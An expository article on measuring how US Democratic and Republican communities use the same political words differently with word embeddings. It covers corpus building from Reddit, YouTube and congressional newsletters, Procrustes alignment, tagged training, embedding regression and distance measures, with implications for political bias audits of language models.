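# Partisan vocabulary in embedding spaces: measuring how US party communities use the same political words differently, and what this means for bias audits

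## Words, word vectors and partisan usage

Members of the US Congress from both parties write about "election integrity" in their email newsletters to constituents. *Frankly Speaking* (Robinette, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats use the term to mean that eligible voters can cast a ballot, while Republicans use it to mean that illegitimate ballots are kept out. Both parties use the term at comparable rates, so counting it doesn't show this difference in meaning.

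Researchers look for such differences with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word based on the words it appears near. Researchers can train one set of vectors on Democratic text and another on Republican text, then compute the gap between a word's two vectors for thousands of words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text by people of both parties, so the same differences in usage complicate any test of a model for political bias.

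### From neighbouring words to numbers

The method rests on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris formulated it in 1954, and papers in the field still quote J. R. Firth's 1957 line, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, someone who had never seen the word "gerrymander" could learn a fair amount about its meaning from seeing it regularly beside "district", "map" and "incumbent".

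Words used in similar contexts only tend to have similar meanings, so vectors built from usage capture meaning only as far as usage reflects it. "Lawyer" and "banker" can fill the same slot in many sentences, yet human raters in a standard benchmark scored their similarity at 1.88 out of 10, against 8.78 for "friend" and "buddy". *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026) tuned its vectors for political discussions on Reddit against that benchmark, and its best setting reached a correlation of about 0.42 with the raters' scores.

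A basic way to represent a word numerically is to count the words that appear near it. Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, describes a table of these counts in which every word in the vocabulary has a row and a column. Each cell records how often the row word appears near the column word, and a word's row is its vector. "Near" can mean anywhere in the same document or only within a sliding window, such as four words on either side.

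Suppose the table had only two columns, "access" and "citizenship". In an invented Democratic text, "integrity" appears 24 times near "access" and 7 times near "citizenship". In an invented Republican text the counts are 7 and 24. On graph paper the vectors (24, 7) and (7, 24) are two arrows from the origin, one close to the horizontal axis and the other close to the vertical. Cosine distance measures how far apart they point:

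cosine distance = 1 − (dot product of the vectors) ÷ (product of their lengths)

The dot product is 24 × 7 + 7 × 24 = 336. Each arrow has length √(24² + 7²) = 25. The cosine is therefore 336 ÷ 625, or about 0.54, and the distance is 0.46. Two arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The distance between vectors of counts can't exceed 1, but it can reach 2 if the vectors have negative entries.

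Dividing by the lengths matters because the dot product grows with the size of the counts. If the Republican text were ten times as long but used the words at the same rates, its vector would be (70, 240). The dot product would rise to 3,360, but the distance would stay at 0.46. Real collections can be that uneven. Yitzchak and colleagues had about 78 million words from Republican forums and fewer than 8 million from Democratic ones.

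Raw counts have another weakness, which is that "the" appears near everything. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, compared three ways of building better vectors. The simplest replaces each count with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), a score for how much more often two words meet than chance would predict:

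PPMI(w, c) = max( log [ p(w, c) ÷ (p(w) × p(c)) ], 0 )

Here p(w) and p(c) are the shares of the text that the word and its neighbour make up, and p(w, c) is the share of word–neighbour pairs that consist of those two. If "integrity" were one word in 1,000 and "ballot" one in 500, chance alone would make them one pair in 500,000. If they met ten times as often as that, the cell would hold the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Pairs that meet no more often than chance get a zero. (Hamilton and colleagues also subtract a small constant before cutting off at zero.)

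A PPMI row has one number for each possible neighbour. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix algebra technique, compresses the row to a few hundred numbers, here 300. The remaining method, word2vec, doesn't use the table. It gives every word a vector, then goes through the text adjusting the numbers so that a word's vector scores high with words that occur nearby and low with words drawn at random. "School" and "university" end up close together because they occur near similar words.

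In the invented example, both arrows shared the axes "access" and "citizenship". The numbers in a compressed vector have no such labels, and two separate training runs produce different axes. Researchers must therefore rotate one set of vectors onto the other before comparing them, a step known as alignment.

Word2vec and GloVe, another common method, produce static embeddings: each word has one vector, however many things it can mean. "Settlement" gets a single list of numbers for the end of a lawsuit and for a place where people live. Contextual embeddings, which come from neural language models such as DistilBERT, give each occurrence of a word its own vector, and a researcher can then average a community's occurrences. (Yitzchak and colleagues call their word2vec vectors "contextual" because context shapes them, but in the usual terminology they are static.)

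Static embeddings, the older type, still work well for comparing communities. In *Dialectograms*, Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) swapped words in a collection of Reddit text to varying degrees and tested which models could recover the degree of swapping. Word2vec, GloVe and DistilBERT did about equally well, but only the static models, Word2vec and GloVe, could also identify which word had replaced another.

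### Four ways for party language to differ

People call several different things "partisan language", and a distance between two vectors for one word picks up some of them and misses others.

The most familiar partisan difference is in word choice. Opponents of a tax on inheritances call it the "death tax", while others call the same tax the "estate tax". Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, connect such pairs to an argument by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" is uninformative, while "undocumented workers are illegal aliens" is provocative, even though both phrases refer to the same people. Frege concluded that meaning has two components, the thing a phrase refers to and the way the phrase presents it. He called the second "sense". Webson and colleagues use the terms denotation and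 connotation instead, which avoids confusion here because work on partisan embeddings uses "sense" for something else.

Ordinary vectors mix information about a word's topic with information about which party uses it. Webson and colleagues took words from the Congressional Record for which one party accounted for more than 70% of uses, and looked at each word's ten nearest neighbours. On average, 76% of the neighbours were words that the same party used more. They then trained a network to keep information about the policy topic while preventing a second network from predicting the speaker's party. In the resulting vectors, the share fell to 59%, and more of the neighbours belonged to the word's own topic. A search engine built on ordinary vectors could therefore answer a query about "taxpayer-funded healthcare" with articles from one side.

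Parties can also use one word in different dictionary senses. Karjus and Cuskley (2023), in *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, collected about 1.5 million tweets from 2021 and classified the users who wrote them as left or right by the news accounts they followed. "Vet" was more likely to mean "veteran" in tweets from the right and "veterinarian" in tweets from the left.

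To see how deep such splits go, the two authors picked eight words, phrases and emoji and rated 320 pairs of excerpts for similarity of meaning, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. Half the pairs combined excerpts from opposite political sides, and half came from a single side. If each side used "vet" with a different meaning, cross-party pairs would have scored low and same-party pairs high. Instead, the words that varied most between the sides also varied within them. People on both sides use both meanings of "vet", but in different proportions. The test was small, with only eight items and two raters, but it is evidence against any strong claim that the parties no longer understand each other's English.

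In other cases, the two communities agree on what a word refers to but differ in their associations or attitudes. Yitzchak and colleagues found "mandates", "curfews" and "draconian" among the nearest neighbours of "lockdown" in Republican forums, and "distancing", "precautions" and "hospitalizations" in Democratic ones. The cosine distance was 0.37. For "reparations" it was 0.35, with "recompense", "redistribution" and "refund" on the Republican side and "colonialism", "abolition" and "inequity" on the Democratic side. For "wars", which both communities tie to Iraq and other foreign conflicts, it was 0.14.

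"Radicals" had a larger distance (0.42) than any of these and fits the pattern less well. Its Republican neighbours include "marxists", "leftists" and "progressives", and its Democratic neighbours include "reactionaries", "antigovernment" and "populists". Both communities could define the word the same way but associate it with different people.

Finally, the parties may just be talking about different things. Hamilton and colleagues found "male" among the English words whose vectors moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, because writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality, though its meaning had not changed. Topics also differ between the parties. A simple classifier that Karjus and Cuskley trained correctly identified a writer's side from the content of a single tweet 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Their vectors for several laughing and crying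 emoji were also moderately far apart between the two sides, because cosine distance reflected the surrounding conversation, although human ratings showed people using the emoji in much the same way.

In studies of partisan embeddings, a word's "sense" is usually a community's characteristic way of using it. This includes dictionary meaning, association and topic, because each affects which words appear nearby. It doesn't include the choice between "death tax" and "estate tax". This broad usage is defensible because researchers can't distinguish these causes from the vectors alone, but readers can easily infer too much from a headline such as "the parties mean different things by this word". To identify the cause, someone still has to check the word's neighbours or, better, the sentences that use it.

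The ambiguity causes problems in bias audits, which are structured tests of whether a language model's outputs favour one political side. An auditor might ask a model whether it supports stronger election integrity laws and score "yes" as a Republican answer. If the model interpreted "election integrity" as better access to polling places, the auditor would have mistaken that interpretation for a political preference.

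### From languages to decades to parties

The technique for comparing two sets of vectors began as a tool for translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) noticed that the vectors for the numbers one to five formed similar shapes in English and Spanish, as did those for common animals. They fitted a linear map from one language's space to the other's using the 5,000 most frequent words and their translations, then tested it on the next 1,000 words. With billions of words of training text, the correct Spanish word ranked first for 53% of the English words and in the top five for 75%.

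Historical linguists had a similar problem, but they were comparing decades rather than languages. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, a survey by Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018), dates the first proposals for tracking meaning with such vectors to 2009. By 2016, Hamilton and colleagues could track words through two centuries of text in four languages. They found that "gay" had moved away from the meaning "cheerful", "broadcast" had shifted from sowing seed to sending signals, and "awful" had changed from "full of awe" to "terrible".

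Word2vec got the direction right for every known shift they tested on their largest English collection. Finding unknown shifts was harder. Of the ten words that moved most in English fiction, they judged that seven had really changed meaning. "Romance" was on the list because some scanned books carried advertisements on their covers.

Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish slow changes in a word's core meaning, as with "gay", from cultural shifts in its associations, as when "Syria" became linked to war. Cultural shifts can happen within a year or two, so a word's associations can presumably also differ between two groups writing in the same year.

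In *Words are Malleable*, Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues (2017) compared how Labour and Conservative members used words in speeches in the British House of Commons. They expected the parties to use "democracy" differently and "lettuce" the same way. Each party used "democracy" consistently over the years examined, but Conservatives connected it with unity, and Labour members with freedom and social justice. Across the vocabulary, abstract words were more likely than concrete ones to differ between the parties.

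KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, extended the comparison to American audiences by treating each community's English as a separate language. From 86.6 million comments on the YouTube videos of four news networks, they built a "CNN-English" and a "Fox-News-English" and translated words between them. A word that both communities use the same way, such as "grape", should translate to itself. The interesting words were those that mistranslated, meaning that their nearest neighbour in the other community's space was a different word. For example, "solar" on the CNN side became "fossil" on the Fox side, and "mask" became "muzzle".

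Some of these pairs are two names for the same thing, such as "Pelosi" and "Pelousy". In others, the two communities say the same things about different people. For example, the CNN anchor Jake Tapper translates into the Fox host Sean Hannity. A mistranslation can therefore reflect differences in which words the communities choose, as well as in how they use the same word.

A year later Milbauer, Mathew and Evans (2021), in *Aligning Multidimensional Worldviews and Discovering Ideological Differences*, extended the approach to 32 Reddit communities and more than a billion comments. They called the object of study an "ideolect", a language that an ideological group shares and that outsiders may not readily decipher. They also pointed out that two communities writing in English do not need a separate bilingual dictionary, as Mikolov and colleagues did, because every shared word can serve as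 its own translation. However, these shared words include the ones whose use is in dispute.

All of this work could identify words that two groups use differently. To show how the uses differ, Enggaard and colleagues developed the dialectogram, a chart of the words that mark each community's characteristic use of a chosen word. Cosine distance and mistranslation tended to pick out rare words and words with several meanings, so they also derived from these charts a score called sense separation, meant to pick out words with a use distinct to each community. They compared a Democratic forum with a Republican one on Reddit. Like everyone who studies party language, they first had to decide how to assign text to a party. Translators usually know a text's language and historians usually know its date, but an online comment seldom states its writer's party.

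## Building a Democratic and a Republican body of text

Asking writers their party is the surest way to learn it, but surveys are expensive, and the people who answer them may differ from those who don't, as Ameen and Healey (2026) note in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*. Training word vectors also requires at least hundreds of thousands of words. Researchers therefore usually collect existing text and infer each writer's side from the office they hold, where they post or how they behave there.

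### Who counts as a speaker

Politicians' writing is easy to label by party because their affiliation is on record. Robinette and colleagues started from an archive of 205,861 congressional newsletters sent since 2009 and kept 10,420 that dealt with elections, 52.4% of them Republican, dating from January 2010 to September 2025. A newsletter qualified if it contained one of 29 core terms, if it contained a looser keyword and was moderately similar to queries the researchers had written, or if it was highly similar to those queries but contained no keyword. The last criterion added 925 newsletters that a keyword search would have missed.

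Selecting by subject keeps out most irrelevant text, but it can bias the sample. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that their queries focused more on fraud and security than on access, which may have brought in more Republican-style content. Official newsletters are also an unusual source because they can't solicit campaign contributions and they go to people who signed up for them. Politicians are often more partisan in friendlier venues, so the researchers think they probably underestimated the differences between the parties.

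Ordinary people supply far more text, but its labels are weaker. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues collected 51.0 million YouTube comments and 35.6 million replies from about 6.5 million users, though their main analysis uses only the comments. To compare CNN with Fox News, they assigned each user to the channel whose videos that user commented on more. Someone with six comments on CNN videos and five on Fox videos would count as a speaker of "CNN-English".

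KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that some people may comment only when they disagree with a video. A Republican who visits CNN's channel to complain would then be counted on the CNN side. After 2017, CNN's videos drew a larger share of dislikes than those of the other three networks, so the CNN label is probably the less reliable of the two. The main patterns held with or without the researchers' assignment rule, which suggests the rule did not create them, but both versions still treat an audience as a political side.

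Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, some of which are openly partisan. Enggaard and colleagues used r/Democrats and r/Republican. Yitzchak and colleagues added r/liberal and r/conservative and used the forum as the label, assuming that most participants in a partisan forum broadly share its politics.

A user's behaviour can make that label more accurate. An, Kwak and colleagues (2019), in *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces*, studied two forums from the 2016 presidential campaign, r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald, both of which banned users who criticised the candidate. They counted someone as a supporter if the person had posted at least ten comments and the average score other users gave those comments was not negative. Of 6,872 active commenters on r/hillaryclinton, 321 had a negative average. About a third of them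 had also posted on r/The_Donald, where their comments averaged a score of 7.5, compared with 2.0 for all comments there, so they were evidently Trump supporters. After also dropping 530 people whose average score was not negative on either forum, An and colleagues had 6,021 Clinton supporters and 66,074 Trump supporters.

Some forums let users display a tag, called flair, that can state their affiliation. Flair comes closer to asking people directly, but it labels only those who choose to display it. Links to news outlets likewise label only the posts that contain them. Ameen and Healey collected about 1.3 million posts from two newer platforms, the left-leaning Bluesky and the right-leaning Truth Social, and found only about four citations of rated news outlets per hundred posts. To score posts without these citations, they grouped posts by topic and used the links in each group to estimate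 its political leaning.

### What cleaning removes

Enggaard and colleagues discarded more than 40% of the comments they collected, which covered January 2011 to September 2022. (Their study first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2024, according to SODAS's *New paper* (2024), a notice from a social data science centre in Copenhagen.)

| Step | r/Democrats | r/Republican |
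|---|---:|---:|
| Comments collected | 903,024 | 1,038,151 |
| Deleted by the user or removed by a moderator | −142,909 | −106,239 |
| Bots and repeated posts | −28,449 | −69,231 |
| Users who posted too little, or too evenly across the two forums | −219,706 | −285,802 |
| Comments left | 511,906 | 576,872 |

(The columns are off by a few dozen comments, presumably because of smaller steps such as removing duplicates.)

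Reddit archives usually keep only a placeholder for a deleted comment. If these placeholders were left in the text, a model would treat them as words that people had written.

Repeated posts distort embeddings more, because embeddings learn from which words occur together. During election campaigns, some users of r/Democrats repeatedly pasted the same information about how and where to vote. A sentence pasted a thousand times by one person affects a model as much as the same sentence written by a thousand people, so the words in that notice would look closely associated in Democratic usage. Enggaard and colleagues found many bots by their signatures, such as "beep boop". They also looked for common words that appeared with unusually few other words, a sign of copied text, and then read the comments that contained them.

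Reddit users often quote the comment they are answering. Enggaard and colleagues removed these quotations because they, too, repeat text. Removing them also keeps Republican phrasing out of the Democratic corpus when a Democrat quotes a Republican to disagree.

The researchers also merged trivial variants by reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "vote" and "voted" share one vector, and by replacing each web link with its domain. Otherwise, the evidence for a single word would be split across several vectors, and a difference in spelling or grammar could be mistaken for a difference in usage.

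The largest cut removed users rather than individual comments. Enggaard and colleagues had read a sample and confirmed that members of the two parties argue in each other's forums. When the same people write in both, the two corpora look more alike than the communities are. They therefore kept only users with at least ten posts, at least 90% of them in one of the two forums. The ten-post minimum matters because most users posted only once, and a user with one post would always meet the 90% threshold.

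The rule counts activity only in these two forums, so it would misclassify a Democrat as a Republican if they argued in r/Republican ten times and never posted in r/Democrats.

Finally, the researchers kept only the 5,738 words that occur at least 100 times in each corpus, to avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of sentences. This also removes any word that only one party uses, so the comparison covers how the parties use shared words but not which words are exclusive to one of them. Robinette and colleagues, who had much less text, set the minimum at five occurrences per party per year and are less confident in their results for rare words.

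Enggaard and colleagues didn't measure how much each cleaning step changed their results, because that would have required a lot of computation. The steps are sensible, but nobody knows which matter most.

### Unequal sizes and different years

Enggaard and colleagues' two corpora ended up similar in size, whereas Yitzchak and colleagues got about ten times as many words from right-leaning forums as from left-leaning ones. They suggest that Democrats mostly used r/politics, a large general forum that leans left, while conservatives gathered in forums of their own. *Latent thematic structures in right and left wing community discourse on Reddit* supports this explanation, reporting that right-wing forums have become more isolated and that their users tend to get lower scores in r/politics than left-wing users do.

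Some of the imbalance seems to come from how the two teams collected or filtered their data, so migration probably isn't the whole explanation. Enggaard and colleagues collected 903,024 comments from r/Democrats alone, while Yitzchak and colleagues had 418,874 posts and comments from r/democrats and r/liberal combined, even though their data covered a longer period.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues cut their corpora to the same number of words before comparing them, so that the vectors would be of similar quality. But equal size doesn't guarantee equal coverage of events. In Yitzchak and colleagues' yearly counts, 2020 to 2022 account for 70% of the Republican words but only 49% of the Democratic ones. They pooled all the years to calculate the distances for "lockdown" and "reparations", so those distances partly reflect the difference between a period dominated by the pandemic and a longer stretch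 of politics. Their analysis of trends mostly avoids this problem by comparing the two sides within each period.

Robinette and colleagues also train separate models for each year, but this makes the samples very small. "Trust", for example, appears only about 30 times per party per year.

The Reddit collection of Yitzchak and colleagues ends in 2023, when the site stopped supporting large-scale data retrieval. Bluesky and Truth Social offer newer text, and they lean strongly left and right, respectively. On a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), the news outlets cited averaged −1.34 on Bluesky and +1.25 on Truth Social. But platform is also only a rough label for party, since 8.8% of the Bluesky users in a hand-labelled sample cited by Ameen and Healey supported Donald Trump.

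### Why a forum is not a party

The most obvious problem is that supporters of the other party also post in a party's forums, and bans don't fully stop them. An and colleagues compared replies on r/hillaryclinton with a version of the data in which they had randomly shuffled the authors. Trump supporters replied to Clinton supporters there more often than the shuffled data predicted, despite the forum's policy.

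Where moderation does work, it creates a different distortion by making the text more uniform than the party's voters. A Republican who criticised Trump in 2016 risked a ban from r/The_Donald, so the forum's text under-represents such Republicans. Filtering users by votes can have a similar effect, because it removes unpopular members of a community along with its opponents.

Those who stay are also unusual. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic even when politics are irrelevant*, compared people active in partisan forums with other Reddit users and found that the partisans' toxicity extended to nonpolitical forums. Yitzchak and colleagues likewise warn that the writers in their data may be more engaged and ideologically committed than the general population.

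The people in these forums may not be typical of committed partisans. Enggaard and colleagues found that users of r/Republican wrote more warmly about Mitt Romney than about Trump, and that users of r/Democrats wrote more warmly about Elizabeth Warren than about Nancy Pelosi. They inferred that both forums lean towards the left of their party. That inference comes from the word vectors themselves, and a survey of the users would be a better test.

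People may also write differently among their own side than in mixed company, in which case a partisan forum captures only one of the ways they write. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025), in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, tested this with more than a million Reddit users. They first sorted forums by how far their members leaned left or right, which gave them 291 left-wing forums, 176 right-wing ones and 2,078 mixed forums on nonpolitical subjects such as music and parenting. Some of the partisan forums were also nonpolitical, such as r/vegetarian on the left and r/Hunting on the right.

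To count as left-wing, a user needed at least ten comments in left-wing forums, at least ten in mixed ones and none in right-wing ones. The same rule with the sides reversed defined right-wing users. The zero-comment requirement is strict, since one remark in r/Hunting would disqualify an otherwise left-wing user. These rules left 671,979 users on the left and 430,148 on the right.

The researchers trained a separate embedding for each group in each setting. In each embedding, they drew one line from Democratic words to Republican words and another from "immoral" words to "moral" ones, and gave every word a position on both. The correlation between the two positions indicates how strongly a group links party with morality. For left-wing users, it was −0.24 among their own side and −0.25 in mixed company. These values are negative because words on the Republican side tended to be less moral.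 For right-wing users, the correlation fell from 0.40 among their own side to 0.12 in mixed company.

On this evidence, text from r/Republican shows right-wing users in the setting where they moralise about party most, while left-wing users write much the same way in partisan and mixed settings. Mamakos and colleagues suggest that conservatives may censor themselves in mixed company, though their study design can't establish the cause.

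The change of subject may explain part of the drop. When right-wing users wrote among their own side, the correlation was 0.43 in political forums but 0.23 in nonpolitical ones. The measure may also work less well for right-wing users when they write alongside left-wing users, where the words most associated with the left included "zoo" and "waterloo". A noisy party line would weaken the correlation even if people's attitudes stayed the same.

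An and colleagues found that a group's vector for a word can also change depending on whom its members are answering. They trained one set of vectors on Trump supporters' replies to each other and others on their replies to different groups. Compared with its position in replies to each other, the vector for "women" moved by a cosine distance of 0.16 in replies to users of unknown leaning and 0.59 in replies to Clinton supporters. For Clinton supporters, the corresponding distances were 0.24 and 0.35. Words such as "accusers" and "harassed" surrounded "women" when Trump supporters argued with the other side, so the topic had probably changed along with the audience.

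The choice of corpus therefore limits what a difference between two vectors can mean.

| Text | What decides a writer's side | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional newsletters (Robinette and colleagues) | Official party membership | How politicians present an issue to constituents | How voters use or understand the same words |
| Partisan subreddits (Enggaard and colleagues; Yitzchak and colleagues) | The forum, in some cases with a limit on posting in the rival one | How active participants use shared words in a partisan setting | How party supporters in general write, or how these users write elsewhere |
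| Comments on news channels (KhudaBukhsh and colleagues) | The channel a user comments on more | How two large audiences respond to the news | Party differences as such, since critics comment too |
| Users labelled by behaviour (An and colleagues; Mamakos and colleagues) | Where they comment and, in some cases, how others vote on it | How one group's language changes with its audience or setting | The usage of people who post rarely or take part on both sides |

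## Aligning two sets of word vectors and measuring distance

Comparing a word's Democratic and Republican vectors straight after training would be meaningless. Training starts from random numbers, so even two runs on the same text place the words at different coordinates, as Enggaard and colleagues point out.

GloVe adjusts its vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors reflects how much more often the words appear near each other than their overall frequencies predict. A dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Rotating the whole set of vectors around the origin changes neither, so the rotated set fits the text equally well. The same is true of word2vec, so training with either method determines the words' positions relative to each other but not the orientation of the whole set.

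### Rotating one space onto the other

The usual remedy is to find the rotation that brings one set as close as possible to the other. Put the Democratic vectors in a table E₁ and the Republican vectors in a table E₂, with one row per word and the words in the same order. For Enggaard and colleagues, each table had 5,738 rows and 300 columns. The task is to find a 300-by-300 matrix W that solves

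minimise ‖E₁ − E₂W‖², subject to WWᵀ = I

The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The condition on the right, where I is the identity matrix, limits W to rotations and reflections. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966.

Multiplying out the square gives

‖E₁‖² + ‖E₂W‖² − 2 × trace(WᵀE₂ᵀE₁)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation changes no lengths, so the first two terms are fixed and only the trace matters. It should be as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits E₂ᵀE₁ into USVᵀ, where U and V are themselves rotations (or mirror images) and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals the sum of the numbers in S, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of VᵀWᵀU. No entry of that product can exceed 1, because it is a rotation or mirror image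 too. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which happens when VᵀWᵀU = I. Solving for W gives

W = UVᵀ

The rotation leaves the Republican space intact internally. The dot products between all pairs of Republican words are the entries of E₂E₂ᵀ. After alignment they are

(E₂W)(E₂W)ᵀ = E₂WWᵀE₂ᵀ = E₂E₂ᵀ

The linear map that Mikolov and colleagues used to translate between English and Spanish was not required to preserve distances between words. An unrestricted map fits more closely, but it can do so by stretching the space, which changes the distances between Republican words. Those distances are part of what a study of party language is meant to measure.

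In the invented "integrity" example, scaling to length 1 turns the Democratic vector (24, 7) into (0.96, 0.28) and the Republican vector (7, 24) into (0.28, 0.96). Suppose both parties use "access" and "citizenship" identically, but the Republican training run happened to rotate all its vectors by about 53 degrees.

| Word | Democratic run | Republican run | Republican run after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
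| access | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| citizenship | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| integrity | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.28, 0.96) |

Without alignment, the cosine distance for "access" is 0.40, although the parties use it the same way, and the distance for "integrity" is 1.35. Fitting the rotation to "access" and "citizenship" gives a W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Applied to the Republican "integrity", it produces

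(−0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, −0.6 × −0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = (0.28, 0.96)

After alignment, the distance between the two vectors for "integrity" is 0.46, the same as when they shared labelled axes, and the distance for "access" is 0. Within the Republican run, "integrity" is 0.04 from "citizenship" both before and after alignment.

That calculation assumed the researcher already knew which words the parties agree on. If the fit also includes "integrity", the best rotation is about 72 degrees instead of 53. The distance for "integrity" drops to 0.22, and "access" and "citizenship" each show a false distance of 0.05. One disputed word in three is an extreme case, and a single word among thousands barely changes the rotation. But if the parties used much of the vocabulary differently, the fit would hide part of that difference in the same way.

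Some researchers therefore align only on words they expect to be stable, such as "the" and "of". Enggaard and colleagues aligned on every word because they didn't want to decide in advance where the parties agree.

They also tried canonical correlation analysis, which transforms both spaces and matches their dimensions by correlation, so that dimensions with more variation don't count for more. They judged the two methods equally good, and the results for cosine distance were close, but GloVe was clearly better with Procrustes at finding a word's counterpart in the other space. Procrustes is still in use, and *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) applied it to word vectors from historical Sinhala texts.

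### Three ways to avoid alignment

Another approach is to train a single space and split only the words of interest. Yitzchak and colleagues replaced every "patriot" with "patriot_R" in right-leaning text and "patriot_D" in left-leaning text, and did the same for 849 other political words. They then ran word2vec on the combined text. Every other word kept a single vector, trained on sentences from both sides, and these shared words keep the two versions of "patriot" in a common space.

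This is simple, but the researcher has to choose the words beforehand. The tags themselves can also create some distance between a word's two versions. "Illegal" and "immigrants" were both on the list, so "illegal_R" can appear beside "immigrants_R" but never beside "immigrants_D". Even if the parties used both words identically, the two versions of "illegal" would have partly different neighbours. Since about ten times as much of the text came from the right as from the left, the shared words mostly reflect right-leaning usage.

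Tagged training also needs many examples of each word. À la carte embedding, which Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A La Carte Embedding*, needs far fewer. It starts from vectors already trained on a large collection of text. To represent one occurrence of "immigration", it averages the vectors of the surrounding words. A plain average is a poor substitute for a word vector, partly because common words dominate it, so the method multiplies the average by a correction matrix. Linear regression on words with known vectors finds the matrix that best turns the average of each word's context vectors into that word's own vector.

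Every occurrence now has a vector of its own, so a researcher can use it as the outcome in a regression. Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, built their method on this idea. In its simplest form,

vector of an occurrence = β₀ + β₁ × party + error

If party is 0 for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican, β₀ is the average Democratic vector and β₁ is the shift from Democratic to Republican use. The length of β₁ measures how far apart the parties are, and researchers can test whether it is larger than chance would produce. They can also add other variables, such as the year, which would help with collections like Yitzchak and colleagues', where the right-leaning text is more concentrated in the pandemic years.

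Rodriguez and colleagues compared this regression with tagged GloVe training on the Congressional Record from the Obama years. They used five political terms and a control word, "floor", which members of both parties use for the chamber where they speak. With the full record, both methods ranked "climate change" as the most partisan term, "floor" as the least and "economy" as the next least. The researchers then rebuilt the collection so that each term appeared in at most five documents. Tagged GloVe now ranked "floor" and "economy" as the most partisan terms. The regression still ranked "climate change" first, and its coefficient for "floor" was fairly large but not statistically significant.

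The significance test is most useful with small samples like these. With the full record, the party difference was significant for all six terms, including "floor", so a significant result in a large collection doesn't mean the difference is large enough to matter.

In a separate check, the researchers asked how many occurrences à la carte needs to approximate a vector from full training. For ten political terms, 50 occurrences gave an average cosine similarity of nearly 0.8. Robinette and colleagues had about 30 uses of "trust" per party per year in their newsletters, so the method would still be rough there. (The usual ways of measuring distance between such vectors are also statistically biased, and the current version of the software, Rodriguez and Spirling's *'a la Carte' on Text (ConText) Embedding Regression*, applies a newer estimator.)

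À la carte uses the same vectors for the surrounding words in both parties' text. If Democrats and Republicans both write "fair" near "immigration" but use "fair" differently, the method won't register the difference.

Contextual models are a third way to avoid alignment. A single model, such as BERT, processes both parties' text, so the vectors for all occurrences of a word are already in one space. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes this as a common workflow for tracking words through time, often after further training on the relevant texts. Many studies then average a word's vectors. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), which examines how new words emerge, did so because a word with hundreds of vectors has no obvious nearest neighbours.

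### What each measure responds to

Cosine distance is the most common way to compare two vectors once they share a space. It responds to any change in a word's average surroundings, including a change in how often people use each of its dictionary meanings. For example, "sheet" had one of the highest distances between r/Democrats and r/Republican. Enggaard and colleagues found that the difference was between sheets of toilet paper and fact sheets like those the White House publishes.

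A word is mistranslated if its nearest neighbour in the other aligned space is a different word. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues use the share of mistranslated words to measure how different two communities are overall. For a single word, this binary result depends on whether another word has a very similar vector. On Reddit, "warren" mistranslated to "elizabeth" because the two names appear together so often that their vectors nearly coincide. A word with no such close neighbour could move much further and still translate to itself. Counting a word as correct if it appears anywhere among its several nearest neighbours would remove cases like "warren", but Enggaard and colleagues expect that few or no mistranslations would be left.

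Comparing lists of nearest neighbours doesn't require alignment at all, since each list comes from within one space. If both lists have k words, a simple measure is

neighbour difference = 1 − (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

The Jaccard distance instead divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists, then subtracts the result from 1. Yitzchak and colleagues list 15 neighbours of "lockdown" for each side, and five appear in both lists: "lockdowns", "shutdowns", "quarantine", "quarantines" and "mask". The neighbour difference is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67, and the Jaccard distance is 1 − 5/25, or 0.80.

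The same calculation gives "wars" a neighbour difference of 0.86, because its two printed lists of 14 words share only "war" and "iraq". But its cosine distance was only 0.14, compared with 0.37 for "lockdown". One list has "afghanistan" and "lybia", while the other has "afganistan" and "libya". When many words are about equally close, small shifts or spelling variants can change which ones are listed, even though the neighbourhood is much the same.

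The remaining measures compare full sets of a word's occurrences, so they need contextual vectors. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one set into the other, as if each were a pile of earth, where work is the amount moved times the cosine distance it travels. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) defines two alternatives. Average pairwise distance is the mean distance between every occurrence in one text and every occurrence in the other. Average minimum distance matches each occurrence only to its closest counterpart in the other text, then averages those distances in both directions.

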